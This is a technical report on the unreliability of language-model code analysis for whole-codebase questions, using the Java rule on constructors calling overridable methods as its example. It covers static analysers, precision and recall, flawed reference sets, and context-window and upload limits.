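# Why LLM-based code analysis is unreliable on whole-codebase questions

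## Whole-codebase questions and the tools that answer them

The correct answer to a whole-codebase question is the complete set of locations in a software project's code that have a stated property, each given as a file and a line. Programmers often need to know, for example, which functions still call an interface the team wants to remove, or which database commands include text typed by a user. For decades they relied on text search, the navigation features of their editors, or static analysers, which examine code by fixed rules without running it. Many now put these questions in plain English to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge quantities of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. The model's list often omits locations, includes wrong ones, or changes when the programmer asks again.

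Answering any question about a large project requires finding the relevant code and then understanding it. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) point out that the facts behind a single answer are typically spread across several files. A whole-codebase question is more demanding because its answer is a complete list, and one omission makes the list wrong even if every other entry is correct.

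### A rule about constructors

One rule from Java programming shows the difficulty well. In Java a class describes a kind of object, and its constructor is the code that sets up each new object of that kind. A subclass inherits the methods of its parent class and may override them, replacing the inherited version with its own. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University publishes a coding standard for the language, and SEI's *MET05-J. Ensure that constructors do not call overridable methods* is one of its entries. Under this rule a constructor may call, directly or through other methods, only those methods of its class that Java's keywords `static`, `final` or `private` protect from overriding. These two classes, in separate files, break it:

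```java
// Report.java
public class Report {
    public Report() {
        printHeader();
    }
    public void printHeader() {
        System.out.println("Report");
    }
}

// SalesReport.java
public class SalesReport extends Report {
    private String region = "North";

    @Override
    public void printHeader() {
        System.out.println("Sales report for " + region);
    }
}
```

Creating a `SalesReport` prints "Sales report for null". Java runs the parent's constructor first, before it gives `region` a value. That constructor calls `printHeader`, Java picks the version that belongs to the object's actual class, and the `SalesReport` version reads a field that is still empty. Printing "null" is a mild outcome. In a similar example, GitHub's *Non-final method invocation in constructor*, the overriding method asks for the length of the missing string and the program fails with an error.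 SEI also warns that such a call can expose a half-built object to other parts of the program running at the same time, or to an attacker. The usual cure is one word: if `printHeader` is `final`, no subclass can override it. (`SalesReport` then stops compiling, and its author has to print the region some other way.)

A correct answer to "which constructors in this codebase call overridable methods?" takes these steps:

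1. Find every constructor.
2. For each one, find the methods it calls on the object under construction, and the methods that those call in turn, since the rule covers indirect calls.
3. For each of these methods, find the declaration and decide whether a subclass could override it. If it could, report the file and line of the call.

Each step is simple, but the call alone doesn't provide enough information. The line `printHeader();` looks the same whether or not the method can be overridden, and the declaration that determines this may be in a parent class in another file. A text-search tool such as grep can find the word `final`, but it cannot identify which declaration a call refers to.

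Sometimes a fault spans several classes. The OpenJDK proposal *Add lint check for calling overridable methods from a constructor* describes a Java class called `FilteredSet` that extends the standard `HashSet` and accepts only elements that pass a filter. Its constructor passes the initial elements to the `HashSet` constructor. That constructor calls a method in a third class, `AbstractCollection`, which calls `add` for each element. `FilteredSet` overrides `add` to consult the filter, but the filter does not exist yet, so the program crashes. A reader who opened only one of the three files would see nothing wrong.

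### What two LLM products answered

Nazari, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Complex Code Analyzers from Natural Language Questions*, put the MET05-J question to two LLM products, using a Java codebase with four violations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reported eight locations, and Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, reported two. All ten were false positives, so both products missed all four violations. Claude Code's answer also varied between runs.

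This test covers one question on one codebase, and both models are older than those on sale in December 2026. Nazari and colleagues were also presenting their own alternative, a system called Merlin in which a model writes a query for a static analyser. They counted the true violations with a handwritten query for the same analyser, so the reference set (the list of locations treated as correct) depends on how they expressed the rule in that query. Under a looser interpretation of the rule, one or two more of the reported locations might count as correct, but probably not ten, and both products would still have missed the same four violations.

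Any recent model can explain MET05-J and will usually spot the fault in the two short classes above, so the result is hard to attribute to misunderstanding the rule. In *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness to poor understanding of the codebase as a whole, meaning where things are and how the parts connect. They suggest that training is partly to blame because it focuses heavily on writing code and gives models less practice at other work on it. How much of the codebase a model sees, and in what form, depends on how the model is used.

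### Four ways to put a model to work

The simplest way to ask about a whole codebase is to paste or upload all of it with the question. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often word fragments or symbols, so even a short line of code takes up several. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. A small project fits inside it. The codebases that Nazari and colleagues used for their wider tests ranged from about 149,000 to 6.4 million lines, and Gu and colleagues mention repositories at Google with more than a billion. If a codebase doesn't fit, somebody has to split it and ask about each part separately, and a constructor may end up in a different part from the method it calls.

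Retrieval avoids sending the model the whole codebase. An indexing program splits the code into chunks in advance and converts each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar content get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way, and the model receives only the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues name the code editor Cursor as a product built on this design. It suits a question like "where do we check passwords?", because the relevant code probably contains words like those in the question. But constructors that break MET05-J need not share any words with the question or with one another. Splitting the code can also separate a class from its methods, and finding a class's parent requires an exact name match, which similarity search only approximates. Ranking chunks by similarity also gives no way to tell where in the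 list the violations end.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, running tools such as text search and reading their output before it chooses its next step. Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex are all agents. An agent can search for exact names and open whole files, so it can trace a call from a constructor to a declaration much as a programmer would. Its coverage depends on what it chooses to search for and when it chooses to stop. The raw search output also stays in its context window, and accuracy falls as irrelevant text accumulates there. Some newer agents hand the searching to a second agent that has its own context window and returns only a condensed result.

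In a fixed pipeline, a developer sets the order of the steps in advance and gives the model one task. In a common arrangement, which *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examines in an industrial setting, a static analyser raises alarms and a model judges them one at a time, discarding those it considers false. The model never has to process the whole codebase, but it also cannot recover violations that the analyser missed. Merlin reverses the order, with the model writing the query and the analyser doing the search. Other systems leave more of the analysis to models. RepoAudit and LLMDFA, which *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compares with traditional tools, divide the search for security flaws among several agents.

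### How a static analyser reaches its answer

CodeQL, the analyser behind Merlin, stores code as a database and answers queries written in its own language, QL. According to GitHub's *About CodeQL*, for compiled languages CodeQL monitors the normal build, the process that turns source files into a runnable program. Each time the compiler handles a source file, CodeQL copies the file and records its syntax, what each name refers to, and the types involved. The database for a Java program includes a table with one row for every expression and another with one row for every statement.

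A query is a logical condition on those tables. QL is a dialect of Datalog, a logic-based query language, and GitHub's *QL language specification* defines its data as relations holding sets of tuples, which are rows of linked values. For MET05-J, leaving indirect calls aside, the query finds every combination of a constructor, a call and a method in which the constructor contains the call, the call refers to the method, and a subclass could override the method. The programmer does not say where to look, because CodeQL applies the condition to every row in the database and returns all the combinations that satisfy it. The same query on the same database should therefore return the same set every time.

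The constructor question is routine for this kind of tool. SEI calls automated detection "straightforward" and lists three analysers that do it. GitHub supplies a ready-made CodeQL query for nearly the same question.

The checks still make mistakes, and they do not all agree on what the rule covers. Version 4.5.0 of SpotBugs, an open-source analyser for Java, flagged calls inside `final` classes, which cannot have subclasses; its developers later corrected the check. JetBrains' *Overridable method called during object construction* (2024) describes a check that treats methods visible only within their own package as safe, although it says that a subclass can override them. The designers of the Java compiler's warning accepted that perfect analysis was impossible and preferred false alarms to misses, so that a programmer who saw no warnings could feel fairly confident. They also limited the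 warning to constructors that a subclass in a different module (a large unit of packaged code) could invoke. Herrmann (2025), in *this-escape*, a message to a Java mailing list, tried the most obvious violation he could think of and was surprised to get no warning. His constructor was visible only inside its own package, so the warning did not cover it.

An analyser can also miss code that it never properly read. CodeQL's tables for a Java program cover the code that the build processed, so the answer may silently omit a directory that the build skips. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three analysers on 20,000 cases of C and C++ code. For one of them, Semgrep, which matches patterns against source files, the logs recorded parsing problems or timeouts in 79% of cases, yet every run reported success.

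Indirect calls are another source of error. To follow them, an analyser needs a call graph, a map of which methods may call which. *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (Zhong, Wold and Windmann, 2026) studied four widely used Java analysis frameworks and found cases where a more precise setting added links to the graph, when in principle it should only remove doubtful ones.

Even static analysis tools can give different answers when run again on the same code. Miao, Mordahl and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior in Static Analysis Tools*, found this in 8 of 12 popular open-source tools. Among the problems that developers had already recorded, the usual causes were mistakes in the analysis logic, parallel tasks finishing in a different order, and code that assumed an order in unordered data. Designers of analysers treat such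 variation as a defect. *Scaling Symbolic Execution to Large Software Systems* (2024) explains that when a warning disappears, the user needs to know whether the repair worked or the tool's results merely varied.

Baradaran, Nazari and Raghothaman note in *LLM-Integrated Declarative Program Analysis* that analysers like CodeQL cannot decide matters of semantic judgement. The question "is this code easy to read?", for example, cannot be translated into rows and conditions. A language model will at least attempt it. Where a rule can be written down, though, the analyser still has an advantage despite all the failures described above, because someone can usually trace its mistakes to the rule or the build and correct them for every file at once.

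### Finding some, listing all, ruling out any

How much these failures matter depends on how the programmer will use the answer. If she wants to show a new colleague an example of a constructor that breaks MET05-J, she needs only one real location. It doesn't matter if the search misses others, and she can check each false report in the time it takes to open a file and look.

Fixing every violation also requires that every constructor missing from the list be free of violations, which is much harder to establish. If a tool finds each true location with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that it lists all n locations is 0.9 to the power n, which is about 66% for four locations and about 0.5% for fifty. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, since a tool that overlooks one indirect call will probably overlook others like it, but a tool that finds most individual locations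 can still almost never produce a complete list.

Security teams face this problem when they fix a flaw and want to know where else it occurs. Gu and colleagues cite an analysis by Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, of flaws that attackers were exploiting before any fix existed. Nearly half were closely related to bugs that developers had already patched. If a team stops after finding one instance of a flaw, attackers can still exploit the others.

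The claim that no violation exists is the hardest to check, because there is no line of code to inspect. A clean codebase produces an empty list, but so does a faulty query or a search of the wrong directory. To trust the answer, the reader needs evidence about the search itself, such as which files the tool read, which ones it failed to parse, and whether the same search finds a violation the reader has planted.

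## Stating the question and measuring the answer

Two programmers can search the same codebase for constructors that call overridable methods, make no mistakes, and return different lists. SEI wrote its rule for constructors. JetBrains also counts calls from field initialisers and from `clone()` and `readObject()`, which produce objects without running an ordinary constructor. sevntu-checkstyle, an add-on for the Java style checker Checkstyle, lets the user include or exclude those two methods (*Class OverridableMethodInConstructorCheck*). Each definition is reasonable, but unless the person asking picks one before the search, nobody can tell whether a location absent from the list was missed or left out because the programmer read the rule differently.

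### Settling the question

Some words have no settled meaning. Nazari and colleagues took many of their test questions from SpotBugs' descriptions of its checks, one of which concerns web cookies built from an "untrusted" parameter. They traced many of the disagreements between Merlin and the reference tools to such wording, giving "untrusted" and "suspicious" as examples. In CodeQL, what counts as "untrusted" depends on a setting. According to GitHub's *Editing your configuration of default setup*, the default treats only network requests as possible sources of untrusted data, but a team working in Java, Kotlin or C# can add local sources such as command-line arguments, environment variables, files and databases.

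Two readers looking for untrusted input can both understand a program that opens a file named in an environment variable, yet disagree about whether to report it. They disagree about who can set the variable, which depends on how the team runs the program. Replacing vague terms with specific criteria helps avoid this. For example, "untrusted" becomes "taken from the parameters, headers, cookies or body of a web request", and "suspiciously named" becomes "called `equal` where Java expects `equals`". A few properties can't be defined exhaustively, such as Nazari and colleagues' example of functions that return personal information. The asker can still name the fields she considers personal and accept that the answer covers only those.

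The asker should also specify which code the question covers. Test directories often contain deliberate violations, and generated code or copied libraries can fill a list with entries that the team cannot fix. She should say whether the search may follow calls outside the project, which is necessary to explain the `FilteredSet` crash because it runs through Java's standard library. She should also name the exact version of the code, because line numbers may change in later versions.

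It is not always clear what counts as one location. Suppose three constructors each call the same private helper, and the helper calls two overridable methods. A list could contain the three lines in the constructors, the two lines in the helper, or all six combinations of constructor and overridable call. If the answer key has six entries, a list of the two helper lines looks two-thirds incomplete, although it leaves out nothing.

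Researchers who score tools face the same choice when they match findings to a reference set. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the security company Snyk, credited a model for naming the right type of vulnerability even if it gave the wrong file or line. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026), a study at Airbnb, used a second model to judge whether a developer who acted on the findings would have largely removed the known flaw. Matching on type alone is too generous for a list of places to repair, because a finding can name the right type and still send the reader to the wrong line. Tal and colleagues expect stricter matching to lower the models' scores.

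The form of the answer also matters. Merlin asks its user to describe the output table along with the question. Fixed columns for file, line and method name let a script compare two answers or check that each line exists. The order of the columns can also affect accuracy. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models whether pieces of hardware-design code met their specifications. When the verdict came before the reason, models sometimes gave one verdict and then a reason that supported the opposite one. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points for three models that gave short answers. Instructing models to trace the logic step by step raised accuracy further, but only when the reason came first. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length.

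With these choices made, the constructor question might read:

> Search every `.java` file under `src/main` at commit `4f2a91c`. Find each call to an overridable method that a constructor makes on the object under construction, directly or through other methods in this project. A method is overridable unless it is `static`, `final` or `private`, or its class is `final`. Return one row for each combination of constructor and overridable call, with these columns: file and line of the constructor; file, line and modifiers of the method's declaration; file and line of the call. If there are none, return an empty table. List separately any file you did not read.

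### Precision, recall and false discovery rate

Scoring an answer means counting three things. True positives (TP) are reported locations that have the property, false positives (FP) are reported locations that don't, and false negatives (FN) are locations that have the property but are absent from the report. The usual measures follow from these counts:

```
precision            = TP / (TP + FP)
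recall               = TP / (TP + FN)
false discovery rate = FP / (TP + FP) = 1 - precision
```

If a codebase has eight violations and a tool reports ten locations, six of them real, the tool's precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its false discovery rate is 40%. Many studies combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. A tool with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 64%, and so does a tool with 50% precision and 90% recall. Someone who has to fix every violation would much prefer the second tool, even though it produces more false positives to discard.

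Recall is undefined if the codebase contains no violations, and precision is undefined if the tool reports nothing. SpotBugs flagged nothing for 24 of the questions that Nazari and colleagues used, so they left those questions out of their average recall. This is sensible, but it removes the cases in which the right answer may be "none". Leaving out undefined scores can also mean that an average is based on very few questions. When Nazari and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for CodeQL queries, its average precision of 0.50 came from 7 of 182 questions.

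A study with many questions has to combine their scores somehow. A macro average computes recall for each question and then takes the mean, so every question has equal weight. A micro average pools all the locations first, so a question with many locations dominates. Here is a made-up tool on two questions:

| | Real locations | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructors that call overridable methods | 4 | 4 | 100% |
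| Calls to an outdated interface | 96 | 12 | 12.5% |
| Macro average | | | 56% |
| Micro average | 100 | 16 | 16% |

Both averages are correct. The macro average describes performance on a typical question, and the micro average gives the share of all locations, across all questions, that the tool found. In the tests by Nazari and colleagues, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 had a macro-average recall of 0.50 and a micro-average recall of 0.21, so a reader who sees only one number needs to know which average it is.

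### Rare locations and complete lists

Real violations are usually rare among the places a tool has to judge, which can sharply lower its precision. Suppose a codebase contains 100,000 method calls, 50 of which break a rule, and a tool catches 90% of the violations while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless calls. It reports 45 real violations and about 1,000 false ones (1% of 99,950), so its precision is 45 / 1,045, or about 4%. Its false alarm rate (the share of harmless calls it flags) is only 1%, but its false discovery rate (the share of its reports that are false) is about 96%. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the tool could flag no more than about one harmless call in 2,200.

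A benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad examples doesn't show this. In Mahmud's test, each of 114 hardware designs came in a correct and a buggy version. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 110 of the buggy versions and only 2 of the correct ones, a precision of 98%. At the same error rates, it would report about 48 real violations and 1,750 false ones among the 100,000 calls above, for a precision of about 3%. The rates probably wouldn't carry over exactly from hardware modules to method calls, but the drop in precision comes almost entirely from the number of harmless calls.

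Reducing the number of calls the tool checks therefore improves precision greatly. If an analyser first discards every call that no constructor can reach, and 2,000 calls remain with all 50 violations among them, the same tool reports 45 real locations and about 20 false ones. Precision rises to about 70% without any improvement in the model.

A tool with 90% recall may still rarely return a complete list. If its misses are independent, it finds 18 of 20 violations on average but lists all 20 only about 12% of the time. To have an even chance of listing all 20, it must have about a 97% chance of finding each one. For a 95% chance of listing all 20, it needs about 99.7%. The odds are better if misses cluster. Anyone who needs complete lists should measure completeness directly, as the share of questions for which the tool returned every location.

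### Where reference sets go wrong

All of these measures assume that somebody knows the correct list, but the list often comes from another tool, which can be wrong. SpotBugs documents a check for `final` classes with `protected` fields, which are confusing because `protected` is largely for subclasses and a `final` class cannot have any. SpotBugs' own test suite includes a class with this fault, `ConfusingParenting`, but Nazari and colleagues found that SpotBugs does not report it. With SpotBugs as the reference, a correct report of that class counts as a false positive. After seeing other such discrepancies, they asked programmers to label a random sample of reported locations and concluded that their original precision figures were probably too low. False alarms in the reference tool lower recall instead. If a researcher had used SpotBugs 4.5.0 as the reference for the constructor rule,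 a tool that correctly ignored `final` classes would have had lower measured recall.

In Snyk's benchmark, the company's own analyser, Snyk Code, supplied the reference set and therefore scored 100%. Tal and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular if the set is treated as complete, and two of their cases illustrate the problem. In one small application, all 25 runs of various Claude models reported SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker alter a database command. The flagged function only printed the command and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. In another application, all 25 runs reported SQL injection in a function that inserted an identifier directly into a delete command. Tal and colleagues think this flaw is probably real and that Snyk Code missed it. The benchmark scored both reports the same way, as findings with no match in the reference set.

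Researchers differ in how they treat findings that match no known defect, and their precision figures depend heavily on the choice. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) scores reviewers against errors that a language model planted, so a correct report of an older defect counts as a false positive. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* counts a warning as false if it involves a file with a known vulnerability but does not match that vulnerability's data flow, on the grounds that most such warnings are wrong. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri decline to measure precision because their list contains only flaws that somebody had reported and confirmed. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had a precision below 9% when measured against bugs that maintainers later fixed, yet reviewers judged about 85% of the findings valid.

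Many of the larger reference sets come from historical repairs and contain another kind of error. A security patch may change a faulty function, its callers and some unrelated code, and the builders of several popular datasets labelled changed functions as vulnerable. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, used AI agents to test 35,849 such labels by running the code before and after each repair. The agents confirmed 57% of the labels, corrected 19%, could not decide 22% and failed to measure the rest. An undecided label may still be correct, because failing to trigger a flaw doesn't prove that it is absent. All five detection models that Zhang and Chen tested scored lower with the corrected labels on both comparison datasets.

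Even a few mislabeled entries can distort a result. Mahmud found that 6 of his original 120 "buggy" modules worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half the bugs the models had apparently missed.

### Building a small set worth trusting

A team can check a tool on its own code with a few dozen cases, provided it knows where each case came from. The quickest way to create cases is to plant violations. For the constructor rule, the set should include a direct call, a call through a helper, and a call to a method declared in a parent class in another file. File names and comments should not reveal the violations. Nazari and colleagues suspect that conspicuous names in SpotBugs' test files helped Claude Code find the answers.

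Planted faults tend to be easier to find than real ones. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,522 papers, reports this from earlier work, as well as cases where the ranking of tools reversed from one test suite to another. Mahmud compared the two kinds of fault on the same 42 hardware designs. Across 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud attributes this to planted faults often changing one visible symbol, whereas real ones sit in code that a person or model wrote to look right. Missing planted violations is a good reason to distrust a tool, but finding them all is weaker evidence in its favour. A tool with a true recall of 86% will also find all of 20 planted violations by chance about one time in twenty.

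Past repairs provide more realistic test cases. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri started with vulnerabilities reported by outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's own engineers. They took the code from just before each repair and kept the case only if a model judged that the flaw was detectable in that code but not in the repaired version. Of the 49 cases that remained, GPT-5.5 found 61% (95% confidence interval 47% to 74%) and Sonnet 4.6 found 71% (58% to 82%). With so few cases, the intervals are too wide to tell which model was better. The method also covers only flaws that somebody had already found, so it cannot measure how well a tool finds flaws that everyone missed.

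Keeping the repaired version as well gives a test for false alarms, since a good tool should report the flaw before the repair but not after it. This exposes a tool that flags nearly everything. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the buggy modules but also rejected 59% of the correct ones. It judged both versions correctly for only 40% of the designs. Pairs for the constructor rule take very little work to make by copying a class that breaks the rule and adding `final` to the method, which is the repair that SEI recommends.

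Measuring precision on real output requires drawing a random sample of the findings and reading the code behind each one. Two people should label the sample without seeing each other's answers, then discuss the cases where they differ. These differences often come from gaps in the wording of the question. Inspection by hand is slow; in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, inspecting 355 warnings took more than 150 hours, or about 25 minutes each.

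Checking a random sample works badly for recall. If a tool missed all 50 violations in the codebase with 100,000 calls, someone who checked 500 of the unreported calls at random would have about a 78% chance of finding none of them, and might conclude that the tool had missed nothing. Planted violations and old repairs avoid this problem because the team already knows where to look.

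## Getting the code to the model: context windows, upload limits and splitting

The largest codebase that Nazari and colleagues used has about 6.4 million lines, or about 64 million tokens at ten tokens a line. The main models on sale in December 2026 can take in about one million tokens at a time. Even the smallest of the 13 codebases, with about 149,000 lines, comes to 1.5 million tokens, so none of them would fit.

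These figures assume ten tokens a line. Google's *Understand and count tokens* says that a token for its Gemini models is about four characters, and *CoReQA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ratio using OpenAI's method. A ten-token line therefore has about 40 characters, including indentation. The eight lines of the `Report` class average only 19 characters, or about five tokens, though most real code has longer lines. Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* equates a million tokens with 30,000 lines, or 33 tokens a line. At four characters a token, such a line would have about 133 characters. Few programmers write lines that long, so Google's estimate is probably cautious. The largest codebase would fill 32 windows of a million tokens at five tokens a line, and more than 200 at 33. A team can find the rate for its own code by dividing the number of characters by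 four and then by the number of lines.

### What the products accept

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of one million tokens for all four current Claude models. OpenAI's *Models* lists 1.05 million tokens for GPT-6 Astra and three cheaper models. Zapier, an automation company, reports over one million for the newer GPT-6.2 models. AI Toolbox (2026), which sells browser extensions for chatbots, reports 1,048,576 tokens for Google's Gemini 4 models.

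The context window usually has to hold the answer as well as the code. GPT-6 Astra can write up to 128,000 tokens, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an input limit of 922,000, which is the full window minus the longest possible answer. In Google's consumer app, the window also depends on what the user pays, according to Google's list of subscription limits.

| Model or product | Context window in tokens | Lines that fit, at ten tokens a line |
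|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | under 100,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | about 92,000 |
| Gemini 4 models | 1,048,576 | under 105,000 |
| Gemini app, Google AI Pro or Ultra | 1,000,000 | under 100,000 |
| Gemini app, Google AI Plus | 128,000 | under 13,000 |
| Gemini app, no subscription | 32,000 | about 3,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (older) | 200,000 | under 20,000 |
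| Gemini 3 Pro (withdrawn) | 1,048,576 | about 105,000 |

The last two rows show the models that Nazari and colleagues questioned directly. Claude's window has grown fivefold since then, but Google's has not grown. *Gemini 3 Pro Preview*, last updated in November 2025, already had an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens.

A long list can also exceed the model's output limit. If each row of the constructor table takes 60 tokens, a 128,000-token answer has room for about 2,100 rows, and Gemini 4's default limit of 65,536 tokens allows about 1,100. That is plenty for most coding rules but may not be enough for a question such as "where do we write to the log?", which is better asked one directory at a time.

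Upload limits are separate from the context window. Nazari and colleagues could upload at most 1,000 files to Gemini. PhoneArena, a technology news site, reported the same limit when the feature was still in testing. Google now allows one code folder or GitHub repository per chat, with up to 5,000 files and 100 MB. Nazari and colleagues could not test ChatGPT because of its upload limits.

A codebase can meet the upload limits and still be much too large for the context window. At four characters a token, 100 MB of code is about 25 million tokens, or 25 times the largest window in the Gemini app. Nazari and colleagues sent Gemini a median of 7.7 MB of text per question, about 1.9 million tokens, which is nearly twice what Gemini 3 Pro could take in at once. Google warns that when an upload exceeds the window, the response may leave out some of the content or miss connections within it. It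 says the risk is greatest for prompts that depend on many details scattered through large files. Whole-codebase questions depend on such details, so the user may receive a plausible list based on part of the code instead of an error message, which would be more useful.

Android Authority, another technology news site, reported complaints that Gemini chats lost track of earlier text well before reaching a million tokens. Complaints are weak evidence, but users can easily test for the problem by planting one violation in the middle of the upload and another in the last file, then checking whether the model reports both.

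The code the model receives may also be out of date. Google does not update an imported GitHub repository when the original changes, so a location in the answer refers to the code as it was when imported.

### Why fitting is not enough

A language model connects parts of its input through a mechanism called attention. For each token it processes, the model scores the earlier tokens for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. To judge the call `printHeader();`, for example, it needs to give a high weight to the method's declaration, which may or may not include the word `final`.

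Because the weights add up to 1, irrelevant tokens take some of the weight away from relevant ones. Suppose one useful token scores *d* points higher than each of *n* irrelevant tokens. The standard conversion, called softmax, gives the useful token this weight:

```
weight = e^d / (e^d + n)
```

With a lead of 10 points, the useful token has 96% of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. To keep half of the weight, it needs a lead of about 7 points among 1,000 tokens and about 14 among a million. The formula is only an illustration and does not predict accuracy, because a real model makes many such calculations in parallel and in successive layers, and it learns during training to separate the scores sharply. Many models also use designs that avoid comparing every token with every earlier one, since a million tokens would require about half a trillion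 comparisons per calculation.

Code is difficult because much of the irrelevant text closely resembles the relevant text. If 20 classes declare a method called `printHeader` and all 20 declarations score equally well, each can get at most 5% of the attention weight. The correct one depends on which class inherits from which, which the model has to work out from other lines.

The order of the text can also matter. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If a question about constructors comes after the code, the model processes every constructor before it reaches the question. Stating the question both before and after the code may help, and adds a few hundred tokens.

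### Supplying exactly the right files

If delivering the code were the only difficulty, a model given exactly the right files would answer almost every question correctly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RepoReasoner* on 14 open-source Python projects. They took automated tests from the projects, hid the expected value in one line of each test, and asked models to supply it. One test, from a climate-modelling project, builds a grid with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes. The language model has to follow several calls through other files to work out that the resulting temperature array has the shape `(90, 180, 1)`. Wang and colleagues had run the tests and recorded which files each one used, so they could supply only those files, up to 10,000 tokens.

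With perfect file selection, DeepSeek-R1 did best, solving 69.1% of the questions on the first attempt. Its score fell to 58.5% when a keyword search chose the files, so perfect selection removed only about a quarter of its errors. The other six models were GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash with its reasoning mode turned off, Qwen3-235B, and three small 14-billion-parameter models (Qwen-2.5, Qwen-2.5-Coder and a compact version of DeepSeek-R1). All seven are much older than the models in the table above, and current ones would probably score higher.

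The failure rate does not apply directly to the constructor question. Predicting a value means following the program's state step by step, while MET05-J mostly requires finding the right declaration. The scoring was also strict, giving no credit for the right text without quotation marks. On the other hand, the models had probably seen some of these public projects in training. When Wang and colleagues changed the input values in the tests, all seven models scored lower, DeepSeek-R1 by about 4 percentage points. They attribute the drop to memorisation, but they also designed the new inputs to be more complex, which could explain some of it.

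When Wang and colleagues increased the amount of retrieved code from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, four models improved and three did worse, with changes ranging from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 4.3. A longer input is more likely to include the relevant file, but it also adds more irrelevant code. Both lengths are far below a million tokens, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about how models perform when a window of that size is nearly full.

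A second task in *RepoReasoner* is closer to a whole-codebase question because the answer is a list. Each model received a pool of files totalling 20,000 tokens and had to name every file that runs during a given test. All of the pool was relevant in one version, and only a quarter of it in another.

| Model | Precision, relevant files only | Recall, relevant files only | Recall, one quarter relevant |
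|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.2% | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.3% | 38.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 91.2% | 35.5% | 31.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 81.7% | 55.8% | 43.3% |

Most of the files these models named were correct, but their lists were far from complete. Even with no irrelevant files in the pool, the best model gave the exact list only 21.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues think the models identify the files a test imports directly but fail to follow the links from those files to others. Finding an indirect violation of MET05-J requires the same kind of tracing.

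Irrelevant files lowered recall by about 12 percentage points for Gemini-2.5-Flash but by less than 2 for DeepSeek-R1, so they do not explain most of the omissions. The test's design may have caused some of them. *RepoReasoner* says in one place that the pool contains every file in the chain and in another that it contains a subset. If the whole chain did not fit in 20,000 tokens, the models could not have seen some of the files they failed to name.

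Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, gave GPT-4o, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder one file at a time from eight C projects and asked for 212 small repairs and additions. The models succeeded less often on larger files and functions. Size may not be the only cause, since the largest files came from particular projects that may also be harder to work on. One file in wolfSSL, a security library, has 125,527 lines, or about 1.3 million tokens at ten tokens a line, so splitting a codebase into its individual files does not always make the pieces small enough.

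Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V2, all now very old, on questions based on programmers' discussions on GitHub. Supplying the whole repository improved the answers only slightly, but just 44 of the 1,563 questions were suitable for this test. Even when the models saw only the question and any code quoted in it, a grading model gave their answers an average of 6.37 out of 10 for accuracy. This suggests that general knowledge and the quoted code were enough for many of the questions, which limited how much the rest of the repository could improve the answers.

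According to Google Cloud's *Long context*, developers using newer models should start by putting everything into the context window, whereas they once had to summarise, search or filter first. This is reasonable for a small project, because nothing is lost before the model starts reading, but it doesn't help with a codebase that would fill 64 windows.

### Splitting the codebase into parts

The easiest way to reduce the amount of code is to remove whatever the question excludes. The constructor question covers only `.java` files under `src/main`, so test code, images and build files can go. A script could also delete the comments, but it should leave blank lines in their place so that the line numbers in the answer match the real files. If the remaining code exceeds a limit, somebody has to decide which files to send together.

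The codebase with the most files in the tests by Nazari and colleagues has 5,785, so it needs six uploads of up to 1,000 files each. Random assignment puts two related files in different uploads about 83% of the time, because each file shares an upload with only about one-sixth of the others. Three related files stay together only about 3% of the time (one-sixth of one-sixth). For *k* files and *p* uploads of equal size, the probability that all the files stay together is 1/p^(k−1). The context window requires splitting the largest codebase into 64 parts, which keeps even two related files together less than 2% of the time.

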